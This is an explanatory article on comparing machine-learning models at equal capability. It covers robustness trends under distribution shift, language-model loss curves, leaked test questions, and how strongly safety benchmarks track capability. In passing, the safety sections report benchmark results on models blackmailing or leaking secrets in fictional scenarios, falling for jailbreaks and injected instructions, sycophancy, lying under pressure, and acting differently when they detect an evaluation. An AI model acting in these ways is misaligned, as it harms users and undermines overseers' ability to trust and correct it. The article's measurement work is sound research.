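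- With label noise at a rate of 0.5, networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, showed an inverse correlation.
- With the same noise, networks that did not fit every label still showed a positive correlation, though a weaker one. These included networks that were smaller, more strongly regularized or stopped early.

Sanyal and colleagues found a similar change on handwritten digits whose color was linked to the label. The correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with more.

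They attribute the reversal to how a model memorizes wrong labels. The features that determine the true label cannot account for a wrong one, so the model puts weight on nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. These weights may do little harm on ID data but a lot when a shift changes the nuisance features.

For example, suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of 1 before the shift, where any positive score is correct, and gives each nuisance feature a weight of 0.1. The shift lowers each feature by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 nuisance features, the expected score is 0.7 and the classifier is wrong about 1% of the time. With 100, the expected score is −2 and it is wrong about 98% of the time.

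The correlation also depends on the direction of the shift. In simulations with label noise, it was negative when the shift pointed mostly against the classifier's weights and became more positive as the shift became closer to perpendicular to them. This agrees with the Gaussian model, in which the line requires a shift direction unrelated to the weights.

In these simulations, more data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when labels were noisy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize.

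The satellite experiment used an unusually high rate of label noise and an artificial link between region and label, so it shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often. It also reveals a weakness in comparisons that train every model with the same recipe. Given the same noisy data and number of epochs, a large network may memorize every wrong label while a small one does not. Researchers should check training accuracy as well as ID accuracy before attributing a difference to the architecture.

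### Comparing model families without a rising trend

Effective robustness is measured against a fitted line, which is a weak baseline on a dataset like Camelyon17. A new model that scores 10 points above the line there may not be unusual. Researchers can instead train each family many times and compare the spread of OOD accuracies at similar ID accuracy. A difference is convincing only if it is large compared with the variation between seeds and between ordinary models.

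A falling trend is more misleading because the fit can be close. In the staining example with the first hospital, the baseline trend is:

predicted OOD accuracy = 85% − 4.5 × (ID accuracy − 85%)

Suppose a model from one family scores 86% in distribution and 79% under the shift. The trend predicts 80.5% under the shift, so the model's effective robustness is −1.5 points. A model from another family scores 95% in distribution and 50% under the shift. The trend predicts 40%, so its effective robustness is +10 points. By this measure, the second model is more robust because it loses less accuracy than expected, even though it correctly classifies 29 fewer patches per hundred at the new hospital.

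Relative robustness exposes the problem when one model is a modified version of the other, because it compares their OOD accuracies directly. For separate families, researchers should report OOD accuracy next to effective robustness and state the slope of the trend.

Matching models on ID accuracy still gives a valid comparison at the matched level, but the result may not hold at other levels. If OOD accuracy rises and then falls during training, two families can reach their peaks at different ID accuracies. Choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy from each family can then miss both peaks. Plotting both accuracies throughout training shows whether one family is better over the whole range. Researchers who choose models by their peak OOD accuracy need separate OOD data for the final test, or the chosen models will look better than they are.

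## Language models compared at equal loss or accuracy

Comparisons of language models use the same controls as comparisons of image models. Architecture usually makes little difference to average results once models have equal accuracy or loss on ordinary text. But models with equal average loss can still differ widely in particular skills, such as copying from earlier in a text. Leaked test questions can also make models look better matched than they are.

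### Question answering

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues applied the method of Taori and colleagues to text. They tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets of questions about a given passage. The in-distribution (ID) dataset was SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia articles. The other 15 drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, film plots and medical articles. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the reference answer.

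The baseline trend came from fully fine-tuned models, which adjust all their weights on SQuAD's training questions and learn to mark the answer in the passage. These models included encoders such as BERT, which read the whole passage at once, decoders such as GPT-2, which read from left to right, and combinations of the two such as T5. All three types were equally robust, and model size had little effect within the BERT and GPT-2 families. However, the three types had different pre-training data, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of architecture.

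The way of adapting a model to the task mattered more:

| Way of adapting the model | Effective robustness |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot: the model sees only the passage and the question | Above the trend |
| In-context learning: the prompt also contains solved examples, but the weights stay fixed | Above the trend |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples, with the answer written out as text | Above the trend |
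| Fine-tuning on a few examples, with the answer marked in the passage | Close to the trend |
| Fine-tuning only a small share of the weights | About the same as fine-tuning all of them |
| Two fine-tuning methods designed to improve robustness | Close to the trend |

When Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose but effective robustness fell. CLIP and other pre-trained image models show a similar decline.

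Higher effective robustness did not mean better answers under shift. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and the two did about equally well on the other datasets. The advantage in effective robustness also varied by dataset. On SearchQA, which uses quiz-show questions, only two of the larger models kept an advantage without fine-tuning.

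Shi and colleagues' objection about CLIP also applies here, because SQuAD is not really in-distribution for a model that never trained on it. Such a model may score lower on SQuAD because it hasn't learned the dataset's conventions, such as the usual answer length, and may therefore look more robust than it is.

### Replacing accuracy with loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 5% gives 3.00, so a lower loss is better. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared models by loss instead of accuracy. On test questions, they measured the loss on the right answer.

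A model's loss can improve while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1% to 10% but still assigns 20% to a wrong answer. Its accuracy on that question stays at zero, while its loss falls from 4.6 to 2.3. In the study, one group of models never scored above chance on a set of hard science questions, yet their loss on it still followed a smooth curve.

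The curve is a shifted power law:

test loss ≈ K × (ID loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are estimates of the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach on each dataset after training on the given data. K and κ set the curve's height and shape. With the invented values K = 1, κ = 0.5, E₁ = 2 and E₂ = 3, lowering ID loss from 3 to 2.25 lowers test loss from 4 to 3.5. Subtracting E₁ and E₂ from the respective losses and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, much as probit scaling does for the accuracy of image models. The curve works like a baseline trend, except that a more robust family lies below it.

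Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which are state-space models, and added public models. To test the effect of pretraining data, architecture or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), they changed one and matched the other two.

Each effect is the area between two fitted curves. Changing the pretraining data gave an area of 0.22, while changing the architecture gave 0.02. Model size, context length and optimizer settings also gave 0.02. The curves covered a loss range of 2 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison across tokenizers. Dividing the areas by this range gives an average gap of about 0.11 bits per byte for data and 0.01 for architecture.

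The study also lists individual models, which can be matched directly. Each row of this table compares a 421-million-parameter Mamba model with a 417-million-parameter Llama model, both trained on about 8 billion tokens. Test loss is the average over five sets of questions.

| Pretraining data | ID loss, Mamba | ID loss, Llama | Test loss, Mamba | Test loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
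| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4, general web pages | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

In-distribution losses are equal to two decimal places in every row, and test losses are nearly equal in the last two rows. Mamba's test loss is 0.16 lower after training on FineWeb-Edu, and 0.18 lower in a smaller pair of models trained on the same data. The effect of architecture is therefore small but perhaps not zero.

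### How much the data effect depends on the yardstick

Mayilvahanan and colleagues usually plot loss on FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis when comparing models, even those trained on other data. They repeated the analysis with loss on C4 and still found that training data had a large effect. But the choice of dataset for measuring loss changes which models look robust, as it did for CLIP.

The Mamba models trained on C4 and The Pile have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu (3.31 and 3.32) and similar test losses, so neither looks much more robust when FineWeb-Edu is the baseline. Their losses on C4 are 3.17 and about 3.7. With C4 as the baseline, the Pile model looks much more robust, because its test loss is similar despite its higher C4 loss.

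A fairer comparison uses a dataset that neither model trained on. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on The Pile have nearly equal losses on C4 (3.66 and about 3.7), but their test losses differ by 0.82, which is good evidence that training data matters. More than half of the difference comes from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on academic subjects. These questions may be more familiar to a model trained on educational pages, just as drawings were more familiar to CLIP.

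The study has other limits. The team's own models had at most about 420 million parameters. The public models had up to 20 billion, but some had too few checkpoints to fit a curve. One group of public Llama models lay noticeably off the team's curves. Unlike the team's models, these used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, a design called weight tying. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this explains the deviation, but they did not test it.

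Loss on the right answer is also a poor predictor of what a model writes when it generates text freely. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still output a wrong one.

### Equal loss, different skills

Later work supports the finding for fairly similar models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 4 million to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several question sets, even when their numbers of layers and attention heads were chosen at random. This remained true when the researchers moved the normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range.

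The relationship between loss and accuracy is not always so regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Using loss to predict accuracy under shift therefore requires checking the fit for each task.

Larger changes in architecture can lead to differences that average loss doesn't show. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examined three 1-billion-parameter models with matched training data: a transformer, a recurrent network without attention, and a hybrid of the two. A recurrent network updates a fixed-size memory as it processes text, while attention gives a model direct access to any earlier token.

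The transformer and the recurrent network had roughly equal average loss, especially late in training. But on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the two models with attention, which means it gave the right token a 10% to 18% lower probability on average. It did better than the transformer on content words, such as nouns and verbs, that did not complete a repeated sequence.

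Two models with equal average loss can therefore have different losses after a shift that changes the mix of tokens. Suppose copying accounts for 10% of the tokens in ordinary text, and the recurrent network's loss on those tokens is 0.15 higher than the transformer's. If the two models' average losses are equal, the recurrent network's loss must be about 0.017 lower on the other 90%. In a document where copying accounts for half the tokens, its average loss would be about 0.07 higher than the transformer's. It would look less robust, although neither model had become worse at either kind of token.

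Li and Merrill also compared two larger models, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, with closely matched data and training recipes. The hybrid had lower loss on most types of token, but its advantage almost disappeared on long repeated sequences. In artificial tests, it was better at keeping track of which person or object had a given attribute, while the transformer was better at predicting closing brackets. The two models did not have equal loss and may also have differed in size. For speed tests done before the training run, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 7.7 billion parameters for the hybrid and 6.8 billion for Olmo 3.

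The gap can be much larger when a task depends on exact recall. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba and the recurrent family RWKV-4. All three were trained on The Pile with the same tokenizer. The models had to retrieve facts placed in filler text. At similar sizes, Pythia was 29.5 percentage points more accurate than Mamba and 34.5 points more than RWKV-4.

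That comparison did not match the models on loss. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues also included Pythia and Mamba models trained on The Pile, and found that architecture had little effect on their loss curves. Their test questions were short, so a weakness in retrieving facts from long texts would not have affected the results much. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that training loss poorly predicted long-context ability among models with small differences in architecture.

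Such weaknesses can stay hidden because the loss is averaged over tokens. If a model copies a string of 10,000 tokens and makes one mistake that adds 3 to the loss on that token, its average loss rises by only 0.0003. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a related result for perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. It proves that if a transformer of a certain type can reliably copy every prefix of an infinite string, there are also long strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

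Loss is still a useful control. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) compared state-space and hybrid models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the model with the lowest training loss also had the highest average accuracy. A hybrid that scores higher on a set of benchmarks may therefore just be a better model overall.

Comparisons of finished models are even harder to interpret. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) reports TruthfulQA scores of 49.4% for the hybrid Falcon-H1, 47.1% for the transformer Qwen2.5 and 36.1% for the state-space model Mamba2. Different developers trained these models on different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of architecture.

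Diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, are harder to match on loss. The loss of a left-to-right model can be computed exactly, but a diffusion model's training objective usually gives only an upper bound on its loss. The two models can therefore have the same reported value but different losses.

### Leaked test questions

All these controls assume that the in-distribution score measures ability. This assumption fails if a model has seen the test questions in training, which researchers call test-data contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes it from task contamination, where the model has seen the benchmark's training examples but not its test questions.

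Contamination of the ID test makes a model look less robust than it is. A model that would score 80% on unseen ID questions and 70.8% on shifted ones lies exactly on the invented trend from earlier. If leaked questions raise its ID score to 90%, the trend predicts 84.5% under the shift, but the model still scores 70.8%, so its effective robustness appears to be −13.7 points. Contamination of the shifted test has the opposite effect.

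One way to detect the problem is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" tried to make its new problems as difficult as GSM8K's by matching the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and by discarding problems when a second person reached a different answer. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models with training data from before GSM8K's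 release also did about equally well on both sets.

The sets are so similar that a model without contamination should score about the same on both. The raw drop is therefore a reasonable measure here, although it was misleading in comparisons where the shift itself made the test harder.

Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop. For a model with 80% accuracy on both tests, the difference between its scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a consistent drop across a family is better evidence than a small drop in one model.

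A model whose accuracy dropped could still do more than recite memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memorization explained the drops. Models that gave higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of one Mistral model gave this text the lowest and highest probabilities in the study, but their drops were similar. Developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on its test problems, by training on similar problems or by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the benchmark.

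Newer studies find that contamination differs between model families, which confounds comparisons between them. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measured signs of contamination on MATH, a set of competition problems. The contamination scores were 26% for Gemma-2-2B, 46% for Qwen3-4B, 51% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 71% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. Two of these models with equal MATH scores could have quite different mathematical ability.

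*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for direct evidence of leaked test questions in four public base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems with their answers, while the other three reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%.

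Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last. This correction is deliberately harsh, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. On GSM8K, the correction reduced ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but these figures imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of the problems that did not leak, compared with 92% of those that did. The leak may have added only about 5 points to the GSM8K score, unless ERNIE had also memorized problems that it did not write out.

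The same researchers tested two newer models on 89 coding tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k but are weaker evidence of overfitting, because the changes may have made the tasks harder. A model known never to have seen the original tasks would provide a baseline, as the two older models did for GSM1k.

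## Safety benchmarks for chat models at equal capability

A new chat model may score better on a safety benchmark only because it is more capable. It may understand the questions better, know more facts or follow the answer format more reliably. Safety comparisons therefore use general capability (skill across many tasks) in place of ID accuracy, and the safety score in place of OOD accuracy.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow capability. The title means presenting capability gains as progress on safety. One of their examples is a set of social bias questions whose text supplies the answer. The benchmark's makers included these questions only as a contrast to ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety result.

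### One score from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues control for capability with a single score per model, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Test 26 open-weight chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. (Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.)
2. Convert each result to z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average model.
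3. Find the weights that make the models' weighted sums differ as much as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
4. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and compute the rank correlation between safety and capability.

The capability score is:

capability score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₁₂z₁₂

The squares of the weights v add up to 1, so if the weights were all equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score captures 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results.

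Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety benchmarks with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. Most of these correlations were close to the benchmarks' correlations with capability.

### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

The table shows a selection of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
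| ETHICS | Recognizing what is ethical | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| RuLES, red-team part | Keeping to rules when a user tries to undermine them | 0.16 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
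| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low, and found high correlations for around half of the safety benchmarks.

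ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI have similar aims, but their scores correlate with capability in opposite directions. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, and MACHIAVELLI tests what it does. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewordings to ordinary language questions. Its correlation with capability is 0.66, close to the 0.62 for the ordinary questions, so the alterations did little to separate robustness from capability.

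The correlations for three kinds of jailbreak ranged from −0.28 to −0.43. With 26 independent models, the standard error would be about 0.2 if the true correlation were zero, so this is only weak evidence that more capable models are easier to jailbreak. The WMDP result is much stronger but follows almost directly from the scoring, since a model loses points for knowing more.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how the choice of metric can bring capability back in. One common metric, the Brier score, has two parts:

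Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of a × (1 − a)

The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Among the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with calibration error alone.

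Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Random numbers would have one too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give a more realistic example from R-Judge, which asks models to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model labels correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. But a model that labeled every record safe would get a perfect score on this measure.

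### From a correlation to a comparison

A correlation can be turned into a residual for a single model, much like effective robustness. Suppose 25 models are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 25 (highest) on both capability and safety, with no ties and a rank correlation of 0.8. The average rank is 13, and the best linear prediction is:

predicted safety rank = 13 + 0.8 × (capability rank − 13)

Model C has a capability rank of 23, so its predicted safety rank is 21. Its actual safety rank is 18, a residual of −3. Model D has a capability rank of 8 and a predicted safety rank of 9, but its actual safety rank is 14, a residual of +5. D is therefore less safe than C by raw rank, but safer than expected for its capability. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 4.3 places, so neither result is unusual.

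The correlation does not compare families. Suppose one developer's three models have capability ranks of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 70, 80 and 90. Another developer's models have capability ranks of 4, 5 and 6 and safety scores of 40, 50 and 60. Safety rises with capability within each family, but the correlation across all six models is −0.54. Comparing the families requires either each model's residual or models from both families with equal capability, and this example has no equally capable models.

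The same caution applies to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from factual accuracy by testing whether models state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The negative correlation could come from differences between the families, and it does not show which family is more honest at equal capability.

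### Three objections

One objection to adjusting for capability is that it can remove a real safety improvement. If a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users benefit, and capability is a mediator of that benefit. Ren and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve by itself. They add that capability increases some risks, such as help with weapons.

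Another objection is that the sample of 26 chat models contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, and all 26 come from eight developers. Models from one developer often share training data and methods. Ren and colleagues found broadly similar results for 27 base models, but these came from the same developers.

Wang and colleagues found that such correlations can be unstable. Among seven models, the R-Judge measure had a correlation of −0.64 with AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when they left out one developer at a time. Correlations can also change as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the Safetywashing study, notes that TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models,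 and considers it reasonable to expect a similar change for sycophancy.

A single capability score may also be too coarse. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation across benchmarks, which leaves about a quarter for more specific skills. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, into a capability score that had a correlation of only 0.60 with success on multi-step customer-service tasks. Two families could therefore match on exam questions but differ in how well they act as agents, which could affect their safety scores.

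The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more skills by merging results from many benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that estimates made this way changed very little when a different benchmark anchored the scale.

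The index has a drawback as a control because it uses each model's best benchmark result across settings such as reasoning effort. Researchers who run a safety test at low effort would then be comparing its results with capability measured at high effort.

The choice of capability measure matters too. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues class the same ratings as an alignment benchmark and found that the ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with their own capability score. The weak correlation with safety may therefore partly reflect the imprecision of LMArena ratings as a measure of capability.

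### Developers at similar capability

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of developers. They measured how often models from 12 developers avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and how well the models resisted jailbreaks. They then ranked the models on safety, removed the part of the ranking that MMLU and GPQA scores predicted, and compared the residuals of seven developers with at least three models each.

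Differences between developers accounted for 51% of the remaining variation on the first test and 67% on the second. With seven developers, about 19% would be expected by chance. Effect sizes adjusted for the number of developers were 0.34 and 0.57, and both stayed above 0.25 when Wang and colleagues left out any one developer.

Among three models with nearly the same capability score, o3-mini acted safely in 99% of decisions on the blackmail and leaking test, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

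The correlation between capability and safety among a developer's own models also varied by developer. On the blackmail and leaking test, it was 0.59 for eight OpenAI models and −1.00 for four Mistral models. With only four models, a perfectly reversed order would occur by chance one time in 24, so the Mistral result is weak evidence of a real trade-off. Wang and colleagues caution that their capability score may miss skills that matter for agents. Their results show that models from different developers differ in safety at similar measured capability, but do not show why.

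The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes differences in resistance to misuse mainly to how much effort companies put into safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, GPQA scores explained only 9.7% of the variation in robustness. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes the trend as slightly positive.

The differences between companies are much larger. Davies reports that experts needed about 30 minutes to find a reliable jailbreak for one recent model and about five hours for a model from another company. The two models were not matched on capability, but capability is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, given the weak trend in the competition.

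*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores models on human-rights scenarios, also found little connection between capability and avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.06 points higher than Kimi-K2.6 on capability but only slightly higher on avoiding harm. If harm avoidance normally rose even modestly with capability, Kimi-K2.6 would have the better residual.

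### Open-weight and closed models

Closed models often do much better than open-weight ones in safety comparisons that don't control for capability. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. The study examined model size and release date as possible explanations for the gap, but neither measures capability directly.

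Capability is a plausible confounder here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones on the Epoch index, and the UK AI Security Institute cites estimates of four to eight months for the gap. The medians from the robot study do not show how much of the closed models' advantage would remain at equal capability.

Wang and colleagues' results include five models with similar GPQA scores. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Both safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

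| Model | Weights | GPQA | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Open | 46.7% | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Nova-Pro | Closed | 46.9% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Open | 49.1% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 50.0% | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Closed | 50.3% | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The closed models in this group have no consistent advantage. Qwen-2.5-72B nearly ties with GPT-4.1-nano on InjecAgent and is well ahead on AgentHarm. The two Llama models have the same developer and similar GPQA scores, but their AgentHarm scores differ by 0.39. Five models are too few to settle the question, and these date from 2024 and 2025.

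AgentHarm can also make weak models look safe, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe behavior. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, and one of the lowest GPQA scores. Controlling for capability can therefore correct errors that favor either stronger or weaker models.

The UK AI Security Institute notes that people with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. This disadvantage of open weights does not depend on capability, and a benchmark that tests open-weight models as released does not measure it.

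### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *DeepSight* (2026) reports that they were less safe on a test of manipulation, averaging 11.6% compared with about 30% for other models. But all three reasoning models scored above 94% on a test of whether models behave differently when they detect an evaluation. These are raw scores for different models, so they do not show whether reasoning makes a model less safe at equal capability.

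Some models can answer with or without reasoning, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights and training. *SafeRBench* (2025) did this with Qwen3 models and found that reasoning made answers riskier in the smallest model, safer in mid-sized ones and riskier again in the largest. This is good evidence that reasoning has no single effect on safety, even within one family. But the comparison did not hold capability equal, because reasoning can also make a model better at the task.

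*CAVEAT* (2026) found a clearer benefit from reasoning effort in shopping agents exposed to attempts to steer them toward worse purchases. GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase in 51.7% of cases at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort but did not improve further. The study also tested models on the same decisions without the steering, which controls for task ability more directly than a general index can. Models' robustness still lagged behind their ability on these unsteered decisions.

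There is some evidence that reasoning models have a calibration advantage that accuracy does not explain. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts on knowledge questions, even in some cases where they were less accurate. Qwen3 models were also better calibrated with reasoning switched on. A few non-reasoning models did better on one metric, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

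Reasoning models are still not well calibrated in general. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that they were overconfident on datasets where their accuracy was low, and that calibration error fell sharply as accuracy rose. Even a model that always states 90% confidence would show this pattern, with a calibration error of 5 points if it is right 85% of the time and 40 points if it is right half the time. The finding is compatible with the weak correlation that Ren and colleagues found, because they compared different models on the same questions, while *Reasoning about Uncertainty* compared each model's results across datasets.

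*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses the Epoch index to study forecasts by 28 models. More capable models made worse forecasts under a rule that scores the whole predicted distribution. This pattern was stronger among the 11 models that ran with reasoning switched on, so differences in reasoning mode do not explain it. Under the Brier score, however, more capable models made better forecasts. The study controls for reasoning to measure the effect of capability, so it does not show whether reasoning models forecast better than other models of equal capability.

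## Interpretability compared at equal performance

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network works by examining its internal parts. A weaker model may be easier to explain because it computes less, so comparisons of interpretability also need to control for performance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *Softmax Linear Units*: a linear regression could replace a neural network and would be easy to understand, but it would probably perform very badly.

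Without a control for accuracy, the less accurate model can look more interpretable, whereas in robustness comparisons the more accurate model usually looks better. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from small language models. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits, the parts of the network that perform particular tasks. A model that had stopped training early would therefore look more interpretable if judged by circuit size alone.

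Loss or accuracy can serve as the measure of performance. Interpretability has no standard measure, but researchers often use one of these:

- **Human ratings:** the share of neurons for which a person can find a rule that explains when they are active.
- **Success in prediction:** how well people or models can predict a network's behavior from an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) subtracts the success rate without the explanation. If people are right 80% of the time with an explanation and 50% without it, the explanation is worth 30 points.
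- **Circuit size:** the number of connections in the smallest part of the network that can perform a task.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has very many connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

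The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They found the circuit for each task as follows:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the network's shared memory.
2. When a switch is off, freeze that node at its average activation on the training distribution.
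3. Adjust the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
5. Count the edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. The comparison matches both the whole model's loss on ordinary code and the circuit's loss on the task. Gao and colleagues varied the target for task loss, and the ratio stayed about the same. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on those nodes.

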